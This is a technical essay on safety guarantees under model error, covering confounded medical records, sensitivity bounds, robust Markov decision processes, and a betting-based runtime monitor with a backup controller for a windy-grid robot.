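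A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. The naive model has one arrow, from treatment to death. The true graph also has arrows from severity to treatment and from severity to death. In the records, 18.25 per cent of patients received treatment and died, 31.75 per cent received it and survived, 7.5 per cent were untreated and died, and 42.5 per cent were untreated and survived. Both graphs reproduce these figures exactly, so no statistical test on the records can distinguish them. Their predictions about actions differ because a hospital that treats everyone removes the arrow from severity to treatment. The naive graph lacks that arrow, so it predicts that the death rate of the treated will stay at 0.365.

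Suppose the hospital's safety specification allows a death rate of at most 0.25. A robust guarantee based on the naive graph would put an interval around each observed rate and check the worst case. With enough data, "treat no one" passes and "treat everyone" fails, and both verdicts are wrong. More data makes matters worse. With 30 treated patients, the 95 per cent interval for their death rate runs from about 0.19 to 0.54, which happens to include the true death rate if everyone were treated. With 100 patients, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.46, which excludes it, and with 100,000 it narrows to between 0.362 and 0.368.

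The same error occurs in learned world models. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) consider Markov decision processes with a hidden context that influenced whoever generated the data. They point out that the usual ways of fitting such a model are inconsistent, because the fitted transitions differ from those that would follow if a new policy chose the actions.

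A randomised trial solves the problem because assigning treatment at random removes the arrow into treatment. In this example, a trial with 200 patients in each arm would detect the benefit about four times in five, whereas the hospital's records would not reveal it, however many there were. An AI system that chooses its own actions while it learns has a similar advantage, and *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers therefore usually assume there is no confounding. That assumption is unsafe for a system that learns from other people's decisions, which is often the only option where experiments are dangerous.

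### Bounds that allow any hidden cause

Without a trial, the hospital can still build an uncertainty set over the effects of its actions, instead of over the parameters of one graph. The economist Charles Manski published the basic method in 1990. To bound the death rate if everyone were treated, the hospital considers treated and untreated patients separately. Its records show that treated patients who died make up 0.1825 of all patients. The untreated patients make up half of the total, and the effect treatment would have had on them is unknown. It could have saved all of them, killed all of them, or anything in between, so the death rate under "treat everyone" lies between 0.1825 and 0.6825. By the same reasoning, the death rate under "treat no one" lies between 0.075 and 0.575.

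Each interval defines a credal set over death and survival. Both sets contain the true distribution, whatever the hidden causes are and however strongly they act. The argument still assumes that future patients resemble past ones and that treating one patient does not affect another.

However, each interval is as wide as the share of patients who did not get that option. With two options and a yes-or-no outcome, the widths always add up to 1 and the intervals always overlap. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) therefore describes Manski's bounds as too conservative to show whether one action is better than another. Neither option meets the hospital's limit of 0.25 in the worst case, although treating everyone would meet it in reality.

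Choosing the option with the better worst case does not help either. That rule selects "treat no one", since 0.575 is less than 0.6825, and so leads to 125 extra deaths per thousand patients. The bound on the chosen option is valid, since the true rate of 0.35 is below 0.575, but this does not ensure that the choice was good.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Most of the models in Manski's sets are far-fetched, since they require doctors to have withheld treatment from exactly the patients whom it would have killed, or exactly those whom it would have saved. To exclude them, an analyst can limit how strongly the hidden variable influences the doctors. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, does this with one parameter Γ ≥ 1. Write x for what the records contain about a patient and u for what they omit. The model assumes that

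1/Γ ≤ odds(treatment given x and u) / odds(treatment given x) ≤ Γ,

where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Setting Γ to 1 assumes that there is no confounding, and letting it grow without limit leads back to Manski's bounds. As *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) explains, the model makes no assumption about how the probability of treatment depends on u, as long as the odds stay within these limits. Γ thus resembles the weight W in robust control, since both bound the size of an error without describing its cause.

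To turn Γ into bounds, consider how the records misrepresent the treated patients. Severe patients are overrepresented among them, and mild patients are underrepresented. The correct adjustment gives each treated patient a weight w, equal to the overall probability of treatment divided by the probability for patients of that kind. Here the weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for severe patients and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for mild ones. An analyst who cannot see severity does not know these weights, but Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, derives limits on them from Γ. When doctors treat half of all patients, the limits are

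(1 + 1/Γ)/2 ≤ w ≤ (1 + Γ)/2,

and the weights must also average 1. For Γ = 2 they lie between 0.75 and 1.5. The lowest possible death rate under "treat everyone" comes from giving every death the smallest weight, which yields 0.75 × 0.365 ≈ 0.27. The highest comes from giving every survivor the smallest weight, which yields 1 − 0.75 × 0.635 ≈ 0.52.

| Γ | Death rate if everyone is treated | Death rate if no one is treated |
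|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 to 0.52 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0.08 to 0.53 |
| no limit | 0.1825 to 0.6825 | 0.075 to 0.575 |
| Truth | 0.225 | 0.35 |

At Γ = 2 the intervals do not overlap, and neither contains the true value. Even after the analyst allows for a hidden cause that doubles the odds of treatment, the calculation appears to show robustly that treatment increases deaths. It also certifies that "treat no one" meets the hospital's limit of 0.25, since the upper end of that interval is 0.225. The intervals begin to overlap when Γ reaches 0.365/0.15, or about 2.4, but both contain the true values only once Γ reaches about 4.3. The actual Γ is 9, because the odds of treatment are 9 to 1 for a severe patient and 1 to 1 overall. At that value the guarantee holds but cannot rank the two options.

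Γ can't be estimated from the records, because the naive graph, with Γ = 1, fits them as well as the true one. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that policymakers choose Γ according to their prior beliefs about confounding, and Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. Analysts can also report the value of Γ at which their conclusion stops holding, called the design sensitivity. Here it is about 2.4, and readers must judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

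Values of Γ from different papers are often not comparable. An older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum compares two patients with different hidden values, rather than one patient with the average. In that model, the same hospital has a Γ of 81, because the odds of treatment are 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild ones.

### Confounding at every decision

Doctors usually make a series of decisions about a patient, and small biases can multiply across them. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which treatment has no effect. A hidden coin toss decides whether a patient will do well. Each day the doctors treat with odds of √Γ to 1 if the toss was good and 1 to √Γ if it was bad, which is a confounding strength of Γ in Rosenbaum's sense. Among patients treated on all T days, good outcomes outnumber bad ones by a factor of Γ^(T/2). With Γ = 2, that is 1.4 to 1 after one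 day, 5.7 to 1 after five days and 32 to 1 after ten.

Worst-case bounds widen for the same reason. The weight for a whole course of treatment is the product of the weights for its decisions. If each weight lies between 0.75 and 1.5, as in the marginal model with Γ = 2, the product lies between 0.24 and 7.6 after five decisions and between 0.06 and 58 after ten. Requiring the weights to average 1 narrows the bounds somewhat. But Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a set that allows a different worst case at each decision may be too conservative for long horizons.

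Namkoong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision, at a known time. Their main test uses a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 1,440 patient states, eight combinations of treatments and at most five decisions. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded conditions often influence the first decision about antibiotics, so they confounded only that decision. With a true Γ of 5, their method could certify, for assumed values of Γ up to 5.6, that giving antibiotics immediately was better than withholding them. A cruder bound on the same decision failed when the assumed Γ exceeded 1.75.

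They also simulated speech therapy for minimally verbal children with autism, in which clinicians decide after 12 weeks whether to add a speech-generating device. In one version, the adaptive policy was worse than giving every child the device from the start, but the standard estimate ranked it higher at a true Γ of only 2. The robust bound showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage. In a second version, the adaptive policy was better, and the method could certify this up to Γ = 4.2. The method performed well in both simulators, but both were built to satisfy its central assumption.

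Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every step of an endless process, but restrict how the hidden variable behaves over time. Their condition holds, for instance, when the hidden variable takes a new random value at each step, independent of the past. They then derive sharp bounds on the long-run average reward, meaning that each value between the bounds is the average reward under some model consistent with the data. In a small random walk, the hidden variable made one action three times as likely as the other, and the bounds at Γ = 3 contained the true average reward of 1.5. Computing the exact bounds is hard, so they use an approximate search for all but small problems.

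Bruns-Smith shows that guarantees depend heavily on whether hidden values are new at each step or persist. If they are new, the visible states still form a Markov decision process, and an analyst can work out the worst case one step at a time. The visible states lose this property when hidden values persist, because earlier observations then contain information about them. In one 20-step benchmark, an existing policy scores −18.2 and a new one scores −15.7. With only the first decision confounded, the new policy's guaranteed score was −16.0 if hidden values did not persist, which is still enough to prove an improvement. Namkoong and colleagues' method, which allows hidden values to persist, guaranteed only −64.5. The two methods define Γ differently, but the second bound remained unusable when Bruns-Smith gave both the same value.

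Unfortunately, hidden variables in medicine mostly persist. Bruns-Smith mentions poverty and undocumented chronic illness, and a patient who is severely ill on Monday is usually still severely ill on Tuesday.

### Newer sets for confounded decision processes

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, extend Manski's approach to a sequence of decisions without using Γ. For each stage, patient state and treatment, they construct a set of possible probability distributions over the next state. If the analyst is sure there is no hidden common cause at that stage, the set contains only the observed frequencies. If there may be one, the set contains all distributions within Manski's bounds. If nobody in that state ever received the treatment, the set contains every distribution over the next states that the analyst considers possible. Working backwards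 from the last stage then gives the best and worst expected outcomes of any treatment policy. They prove that these bounds are sharp, so no method could improve on them without further assumptions.

The hidden cause can have any strength, but its direct effect must not outlast one stage, so it could be a brief flare of symptoms but not chronic frailty. The analyst also has to supply the causal graph and the list of possible next states. If the list omits a state that can occur, the model will be missing a transition. Alvarez and Ferrando recommend the policy with the best worst case. For the one-stage hospital, where their bounds coincide with Manski's, that would again mean treating no one. However, they let the analyst shrink the sets with results from a small randomised study, which would correct the choice.

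Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) study a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout treatment in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Given one patient's record, they look for the policy that would have done best in the worst case. They use the same sepsis simulator and hide the fact that 20 per cent of the patients have diabetes. Their parameter limits how much the hidden variable can change the odds of each next state. They estimate it by hiding each recorded vital sign in turn and measuring how much the odds change.

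For ten diabetic patients who had received suboptimal treatment, the resulting policies improved the score by an average of 7.4, on a scale where death counts as −10 and discharge as +10. The method had predicted a gain of only 3.4, which was a conservative estimate. For ten patients without diabetes, it predicted a loss of 0.5, but the score rose by 5.0. The spread around all these averages was 7 to 11 points, so the experiment is encouraging at most.

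Estimating the parameter this way assumes that no hidden variable matters more than the strongest recorded one. That was a reasonable guess for diabetes in the simulator, but it could fail badly in the hospital example if the variable missing from the records was the one that mattered most to the doctors. If the strongest recorded variable were age, and age changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 2, an analyst using this method would set Γ to 2 and get the two intervals that miss the truth.

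Other work is less developed or needs more information. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) extends the marginal sensitivity model to treatments over time and obtains sharp bounds for two decisions, but reports that practical estimators are difficult to construct. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxies, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. If the proxies are informative enough, the analyst can recover the expected rewards themselves rather than bounds on them. Their method replaces an assumption about how strong the hidden cause is with one about how well the records reflect it.

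### Must a robust agent know the causal structure?

All of these methods depend on an analyst to say where hidden causes may act. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem that bears on whether a capable AI system could cope with new conditions without a causal model, or could find the right one for itself. The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility. Before the decision, someone may change the environment by fixing a variable or altering its value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is the best achievable expected utility minus the agent's own expected utility.

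Under the theorem, if an agent has zero regret under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, its decisions alone determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects its utility, including variables it never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links.

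The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose an agent must predict whether a simulated patient will deteriorate, and scores 1 if right and 0 otherwise. The experimenters tell it that with probability q they will only cure the patient's infection, and that otherwise they will cure the infection and also force a deterioration. If the chance of deterioration after a cure alone is p, the overall chance is 1 − q(1 − p). An optimal agent switches its prediction when this falls to one half, so a switch at q = 0.625 means that p is 0.2. The experimenters can repeat the procedure for patients they have deliberately infected, and if the probability differs, infection affects deterioration.

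Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions after such changes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) applies a related idea to planning with incomplete observations. Its planner treats each change as an intervention on a causal model and tracks both the current state and which change has probably occurred.

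If the theorem applied to a deployed system, engineers could in principle extract a causal world model from its behaviour and use it in a safety argument. Richens and Everitt did this for randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and the recovered models became less accurate as they allowed more regret. But the theorem's assumptions limit what it offers for safety:

- The agent's decision must not influence the environment variables that affect its utility. This covers prediction and classification, but excludes Markov decision processes and any treatment that works by changing the patient's condition. Richens and Everitt expect that they can remove this restriction.
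- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average.
- The agent must perform well under changes to every relevant variable, including the hidden ones. Good performance on past records does not establish this.
- The changes must leave the list of variables as it is. The theorem therefore says nothing about an agent that meets a variable or a kind of harm that was absent from the original environment.

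The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine, and the hospital's records do not determine one. Two hospitals could have identical records even though the naive graph is correct in one and severity is the hidden cause in the other. A system trained only on those records must recommend the same policy in both. If it recommends treating everyone, the death rate in the first hospital will be 0.215 higher than necessary. If it recommends treating no one, the death rate in the second will be 0.125 higher than necessary.

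## A robust Markov model of a windy grid, and a monitor that tests it

Engineers who test a robot have two advantages over the hospital. They know how the robot chooses its moves, so no hidden cause can distort the link between moves and results, and they can compare the model's prediction with the outcome after every step. They usually use a robust Markov decision process (MDP), which, like the credal set for the delivery robot, can cover influences that nobody thought of if their effect is small enough. If the effect is too large, a monitor that runs alongside the robot may detect the mismatch between predictions and outcomes, though perhaps only after the robot has done harm.

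### Robust Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the probability of the next state s′, written P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the current state s and the action a. This is the Markov property. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose the specification forbids certain states, and let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching one of them that any policy can achieve from s. Then V is 1 in the forbidden states, 0 in states where the task has ended safely, and everywhere else

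V(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

In a robust MDP, the planner prepares for the worst distribution in the uncertainty set U(s, a):

V(s) = min over a, max over p in U(s, a), of Σ p(s′) V(s′).

If the set is defined by a probability interval for each successor, the inner maximum is easy to find. The planner assigns each successor its lower limit, then gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous successors first, up to their upper limits.

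This equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. That is correct only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that any distribution allowed for one state and action can occur together with any distribution allowed for the others. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the distributions for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not those for different states. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that finding an optimal robust policy is NP-hard for general sets, so probably no algorithm can solve all large cases quickly. Rectangularity makes the calculation practical, but it also changes which structural errors the set covers.

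### An omitted wind

Kurečka and colleagues use a robot on a line of cells as their running example. At each step the robot chooses left or right. According to the model, it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips one cell the other way. To allow for error, the designers widen the 0.75 to an interval from 0.65 to 0.85, separately for every cell and direction.

The real line has a wind, which the model has no variable for. At every step, the wind shifts a probability of 0.2 from the left neighbour to the right one. A move to the right then succeeds with probability 0.95 and a move to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the interval. A wind of 0.1 would give 0.85 and 0.65, which lie just inside the interval, so the guarantee would hold even though nobody had considered wind.

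To see what this means for safety, suppose that the robot's dock is three cells to its left and a flight of stairs three cells to its right. The robot always chooses left until it reaches one or the other. If each move succeeds with probability p, it ends on the stairs with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))³).

| Case | Probability that a move to the left succeeds | Probability of ending on the stairs |
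|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.75 | 3.6% |
| Worst case in the set, or a wind of 0.1 | 0.65 | 13.5% |
| Wind of 0.2 | 0.55 | 35.4% |

Designers who tolerate a risk of 15 per cent would have a correct proof that the robot is safe under every model in the set, but the real robot would fall in more than a third of its crossings. The wind is a missing influence, like the fast dynamics in Rohrs's plant, but here widening the numerical ranges helps because the set directly bounds the probability of the next state. An interval from 0.55 to 0.95 would contain the true probability, but the certified risk would rise to 35.4 per cent, which is more than the designers tolerate.

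### What rectangularity covers and what it costs

Suppose now that the robot moves one cell to the right and then one cell back. If the designers knew that the only uncertainty was a steady wind w between −0.1 and 0.1, with positive values blowing to the right, both moves would succeed with probability

(0.75 + w)(0.75 − w) = 0.5625 − w²,

which is at least 0.5525. The rectangular set allows each move its own worst value, so it guarantees only 0.65² = 0.4225. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* makes the general point that replacing a set by a larger, rectangular one can only lower the guaranteed value. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not respond to the drone's policy, so reasoning only about the worst case may be too conservative.

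In return, the rectangular guarantee covers a wind that changes. If the wind blows left during the first move and right during the second, both moves succeed with probability exactly 0.4225, and a guarantee that assumed a steady wind would be false. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves a general version for policies that depend only on the current state. Suppose the transition probabilities can change at every step, depending on everything that has happened so far, but must stay in a compact rectangular set. The worst case is then no worse than under the worst fixed table of probabilities. A planner can therefore search only fixed tables and still obtain a guarantee that covers changing ones.

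The set can cover hidden variables and memory because the robust guarantee requires only that the next state's probabilities, given the whole history so far, stay in the set. Worn wheels, a draining battery or a damp patch of floor may affect the robot for hours, and the real process is then not Markov in the variables that the model tracks. Persistent hidden variables caused trouble in Bruns-Smith's medical calculations because they broke the Markov property, but the robust guarantee does not need the real system to have that property.

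The true probabilities must lie in the set given the whole history, so it matters whether the wind persists. Suppose a wind of 0.2 blows half the time. If each step is windy or calm independently of the others, the wind's average effect is 0.1, and the true probabilities lie in the set. If the wind blows either all day or not at all, its average effect on a randomly chosen day is still 0.1, but the history gives information about the wind. After one successful move to the right, the probability that the wind is blowing rises from 0.5 to 0.56, and the probability that the next such move succeeds rises from 0.85 to 0.86, just outside the set. After many successful moves to the right, the probability of success approaches 0.95. The set therefore covers a persistent hidden cause only if its effect is small enough to keep the true probabilities in the set even on the days when it is present.

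Covering a changing world also removes the benefit of learning. In an example adapted from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a robot must choose between two doors, only one of which leads to its dock. If the right door is always the same, the robot can discover it on the first trip and expects only half a failure in ten trips. If the right door may change on every trip, earlier trips don't show which door is right. The best robust policy then tosses a coin each time, and the best it can guarantee is five expected failures in ten trips.

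### Successors with probability zero

Wind changes the probabilities of transitions that the model already includes. Omitting a transition is a different problem, and the uncertainty set may or may not cover it, depending on how the designers measure distance between distributions.

A simple model has three states: approaching the dock, docked and crashed. The dock is one cell ahead of the robot, and the stairs are two cells beyond the dock. In the model, each attempt docks the robot with probability 0.9 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.1. The model includes the crashed state but gives the robot zero probability of reaching it from the approaching state. In reality, the robot sometimes overshoots the dock. It docks with probability 0.88, stays put with probability 0.10 and crashes with probability 0.02. Since it keeps trying until it docks or crashes, its chance of eventually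 crashing is 0.02/0.90, or about 2.2 per cent.

Many robust planners use a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that economists also use to penalise doubtful models. With p₀ as the original distribution, the ball of radius r, in the form that *DR-SAC* (2025) uses for robust reinforcement learning, contains every p with

Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p₀(s′)) ≤ r.

If p₀ assigns zero probability to a crash and p assigns it a positive probability, the sum contains a division by zero and is infinite, so no model in the set allows that crash at any finite radius. For the same reason, a transition that is certain in the original model is certain in every model in the set. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this property in a proof about three-state models, where two states that cannot be left in the original model cannot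 be left in any model in the set.

KL balls can, however, remove transitions. A distribution in which the robot always docks at the first attempt has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. A ball of radius 0.11 therefore includes a model without the harmless delay but no model with the crash. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the exact radius below which such a ball keeps all the original transitions. Like KL balls, multiplicative intervals cannot add transitions. If the designers allow each probability to vary by 10 per cent of its value, a probability of zero stays zero.

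Total variation, the distance that Simeone uses for credal sets, does not have this limitation. A ball of radius 0.05 contains every distribution formed by moving up to 0.05 of the probability from some successors to others, which may include a crash. But many published methods exclude moves to new successors. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* that earlier learning results for total-variation balls used a definition that implicitly ruled them out. Two papers could therefore both report robustness within a total-variation distance of 0.05 but differ on whether a crash is possible.

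A Wasserstein ball accounts for distances between states. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest possible sum of m × d over the moves that turn one into the other, where each move shifts a probability m over a distance d. The stairs are two cells beyond the dock, so a ball of radius 0.1 allows a probability of up to 0.05 to move from the dock to the stairs. If the stairs were 20 cells beyond the dock, the limit would be 0.005. A Wasserstein ball therefore suits slips and overshoots, which usually carry a robot only a little too far.

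| Uncertainty set for an attempt to dock | Highest probability of a crash per attempt | Upper probability of an eventual crash |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball, any radius | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation 0.05, original successors only | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation 0.05, any successor | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| Wasserstein 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| Truth | 0.02 | 2.2% |

The last two sets give valid bounds, but the bounds can be loose. If the designers apply the same ball to the docked state, the model allows a parked robot to crash with probability 0.05 at every later step, so the upper probability of an eventual crash is 1. The designers therefore have to decide where surprising transitions are possible and use a much smaller set elsewhere, perhaps a single distribution for a robot with its motors off. A Wasserstein ball also requires a sensible distance for every possible failure. The distance between two cells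 on a floor is easy to define, but it is hard to say how far a docked robot is from one with a burning battery.

New successors also make learning harder. Lu and colleagues study a learner that can practise only in a training environment but must perform well in every environment within a total-variation ball around it. The real environment may lead to states that the training environment never reaches, so the learner cannot find out what to do there. They call this the curse of support shift, where the support is the set of successors with positive probability. They prove that, for some problems, every learning algorithm's total loss grows in proportion to the number of training episodes, so the average loss per episode never goes to zero.

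To fix this, they assume that the worst state has a value of exactly zero. Because the learner already has this value, it can account for a jump to that state without having seen one, using only transitions that the training environment can produce. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) makes the same assumption for problems with several agents. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) makes a related assumption, that there are inescapable failure states that give no reward. This is reasonable for a crash that ends the task, but it does not help with a robot that slips into an unfamiliar room and has to find a safe way out.

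### A monitor that bets against the model

Kurečka and colleagues show how to test, while the robot runs, whether the real system lies in the set. Their monitor keeps a number called its wealth, which starts at 1, and repeats the following steps:

1. Before each move, the monitor assigns a payoff of zero or more to every possible next state. The payoffs may depend on everything observed so far.
2. The payoffs must form a fair bet, which means that their expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the uncertainty set.
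3. After the move, the monitor multiplies its wealth by the payoff of the state that the robot reached.
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the monitor raises an alarm. The designers choose α, the probability of a false alarm that they will accept.

Take a robot that always moves right. A payoff of 1.1 for a successful move and 0.4 for a slip is a fair bet, because the distribution in the set that most favours the bettor has a success probability of 0.85, and 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If the real system lies in the set, wealth therefore cannot grow on average. But with the wind of 0.2, a move succeeds with probability 0.95, and the average change in the logarithm of wealth per step is

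0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045.

For α = 0.01 the wealth has to reach 100. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, this takes roughly 100 steps. For α = 0.05 it takes about 67.

The limit on false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the real system lies in the set, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 1/α, its expected wealth at any later time is still at most 1, because every bet was fair. But its wealth is at least 1/α whenever an alarm has occurred, so the probability of an alarm cannot exceed α without pushing the expected wealth above 1. The limit applies to the whole run, however long, whereas an ordinary statistical test with a 1 per cent error rate would eventually raise a false alarm if it were repeated after every step.

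A good bet has to make the logarithm of wealth grow, which a high expected payoff does not ensure. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and its expected payoff in the wind is 1.12, but the first slip permanently reduces the wealth to zero. If the true distribution were known, the best payoff for each outcome would be its true probability divided by its probability under the closest distribution in the set. For moves to the right, this gives about 1.12 for a success and 0.33 for a slip, so the payoffs of 1.1 and 0.4 are close to the best. Kurečka and colleagues prove that for uncertainty sets with flat sides, such as intervals, any valid monitor has a betting counterpart that raises the alarm no later.

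A wind that starts late is harder to detect with fixed payoffs. If 1,000 calm moves come first, each successful with probability 0.75, the logarithm of wealth falls to about −158. Once the wind starts, the monitor then takes about 3,600 steps to raise an alarm. An adaptive monitor can limit the loss by setting all payoffs to 1 while the data fit the model. Kurečka and colleagues also mention e-detectors, a variant of the method for systems that leave the set at an unknown time.

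### What the monitor has to look at

The real system's probabilities are unknown, so a practical monitor has to learn which bets work. One earlier design estimates the transition probabilities separately in every state. It can in principle detect any mismatch tied to particular states, but it learns slowly because evidence about the wind in one cell does not improve its estimates for other cells. A second design, by Thomas Henzinger and colleagues, combines evidence from all states. It records the probability the model assigned to each outcome, but not which outcome occurred.

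In the windy line, this second design can miss the wind completely. Suppose the robot chooses left and right equally often. The model gives every slip a probability of 0.25, but the true probability is 0.05 after a choice of right and 0.45 after a choice of left, which averages 0.25. Slips therefore occur exactly as often overall as the model predicts, and no bet based only on predicted probabilities can gain wealth in the long run. The robot still drifts to the right, and a monitor that includes the robot's coordinates can detect this.

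Kurečka and colleagues therefore let designers choose which features of the history the bets depend on. Their monitor divides its initial wealth equally among 300 betting rules that weight the features differently. The rules that do best come to hold most of the wealth. They prove that, for an exact version that averages over infinitely many rules, the logarithm of wealth after T steps trails that of the best single rule by an amount that grows only like ln T.

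The monitors were tested on 925 cases in 23 environments. Eighteen were standard test models, such as communication protocols. In these, the original was the true system and an altered copy was the model. The other five were grids with a wind that the model omitted. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with α set to 0.05. In the 148 cases where the true system belonged to the model or set under test, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent, as the theorem requires.

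To measure detection, they compared the monitors with an idealised "oracle" that knew the true probabilities. The new monitor missed 5.0 per cent of the roughly 210,000 runs in which the oracle raised an alarm. Henzinger's design, which they had adapted to work with uncertainty sets, missed 15.8 per cent, and the state-by-state design missed 21.5 per cent. In these tests the new monitor used only the predicted probabilities as features, so it too was unable to detect some errors on the grids. With the robot's coordinates added, it detected nearly twice as many of the grid runs as before, which was 3.0 times as many as Henzinger's design and 5.6 times as many as the state-by-state one.

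In a smaller example, a robot on a windy line of 13 cells chose left nine times out of ten. Detection took the oracle about 130 steps on average, the monitor with coordinates about 350, a version of Henzinger's design about 1,200, and the state-by-state monitor about 2,100.

The results are strong evidence for this method of pooling data, but the coordinates worked so well because the wind blew in the same direction everywhere. For a wind that blew only at night, the useful feature would be the time of day. Choosing features requires a guess about the form of the structural error. A bad guess delays or prevents the alarm but does not increase the risk of a false one.

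None of these experiments included a missing transition. The altered models kept every transition of the original, and the wind was always weaker than the slips. For missing transitions, the monitor sounds the alarm as soon as the robot reaches a state that every distribution in the set rules out. This helps if the first missing transition is harmless, such as a slip of two cells in the middle of an empty room. In the docking example, however, the first one is the crash itself, so the alarm comes too late. A monitor that tracks only the robot's position also has no data on whether the battery has caught fire.

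### How much harm can come before the alarm

The original bound on harm holds only while the real system stays in the set. The monitor limits the probability of a false alarm, but it does not generally bound the probability of an accident when the model is wrong. A long run without an alarm does not prove that the model is right, since the monitor may be using the wrong features.

The robot that heads left for its dock shows how large the gap can be. When the monitor bets on moves to the left, even the best possible payoffs increase the logarithm of wealth by only 0.021 per step, so an alarm at α = 0.01 takes about 217 steps. A crossing lasts about nine steps on average. If someone carries the robot back to its starting point after each crossing, it completes about 25 crossings before the alarm and falls down the stairs in about nine of them.

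An oracle monitor limits the probability of harm before the alarm. Its wealth equals the true probability of the history so far divided by the probability of that history under a model in the set. Before the alarm, this ratio is below 1/α, so the history is less than 1/α times as probable in reality as under that model. If the original guarantee bounds the probability of harm by δ, the probability of harm before the alarm is therefore at most δ/α. With δ at one in 10,000 and α at 0.01, that is 1 per cent. In the stairs example, δ is 0.135 for a single crossing, so the limit exceeds 1 and is useless. A real monitor does not know the true probabilities, and its wealth may stay low while the robot does things that are almost impossible under the model.

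### Switching to a backup controller

An alarm prevents further harm only if there is something safer to do. A common arrangement pairs a capable main controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can verify, with a simple backup that engineers have verified. The engineers compute a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup keeps the risk within the agreed limit. Before each move, a switch checks whether every state the robot might reach next lies in that region. If any does not, or the monitor has raised an alarm, the backup takes over. ARIA, a British government research funder, plans to use run-time monitoring in a similar way for AI systems.

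The switch has to check the recovery region at every step, because by the time the alarm sounds the robot may be somewhere the backup cannot save it. But the engineers need a world model to compute the region, and if they use the model that the monitor tests, an alarm is also a reason to doubt the backup. Suppose the backup on the windy line is to always head left, and the dock and the stairs are still six cells apart. With success probabilities between 0.65 and 0.85 and a risk limit of 15 per cent, the recovery region includes the three cells nearest the dock. In the actual wind, the risk from the third cell is 35.4 per cent.

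Engineers can verify the backup against a wider set than they use for the main controller. If the set covers success probabilities from 0.55 to 0.95, it includes the wind of 0.2, and the backup's guarantee still holds after the alarm. But the recovery region then shrinks to the one cell next to the dock, where the risk is 9.5 per cent, compared with 21 per cent from two cells away. A main controller that has to stay within reach of this backup can therefore hardly leave the dock.

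Other shared assumptions are easier to overlook. The switch uses the model to list the states the robot might reach next, so a transition missing from the model can carry the robot out of the recovery region without warning. The two controllers and the monitor may also rely on the same sensors, in which case a faulty position reading would mislead all three.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) notes that many methods that try to keep a system safe while it learns similarly assume an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment or need to know the full dynamics. Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mainly in one corridor of a warehouse and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and the robot has never encountered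 them.

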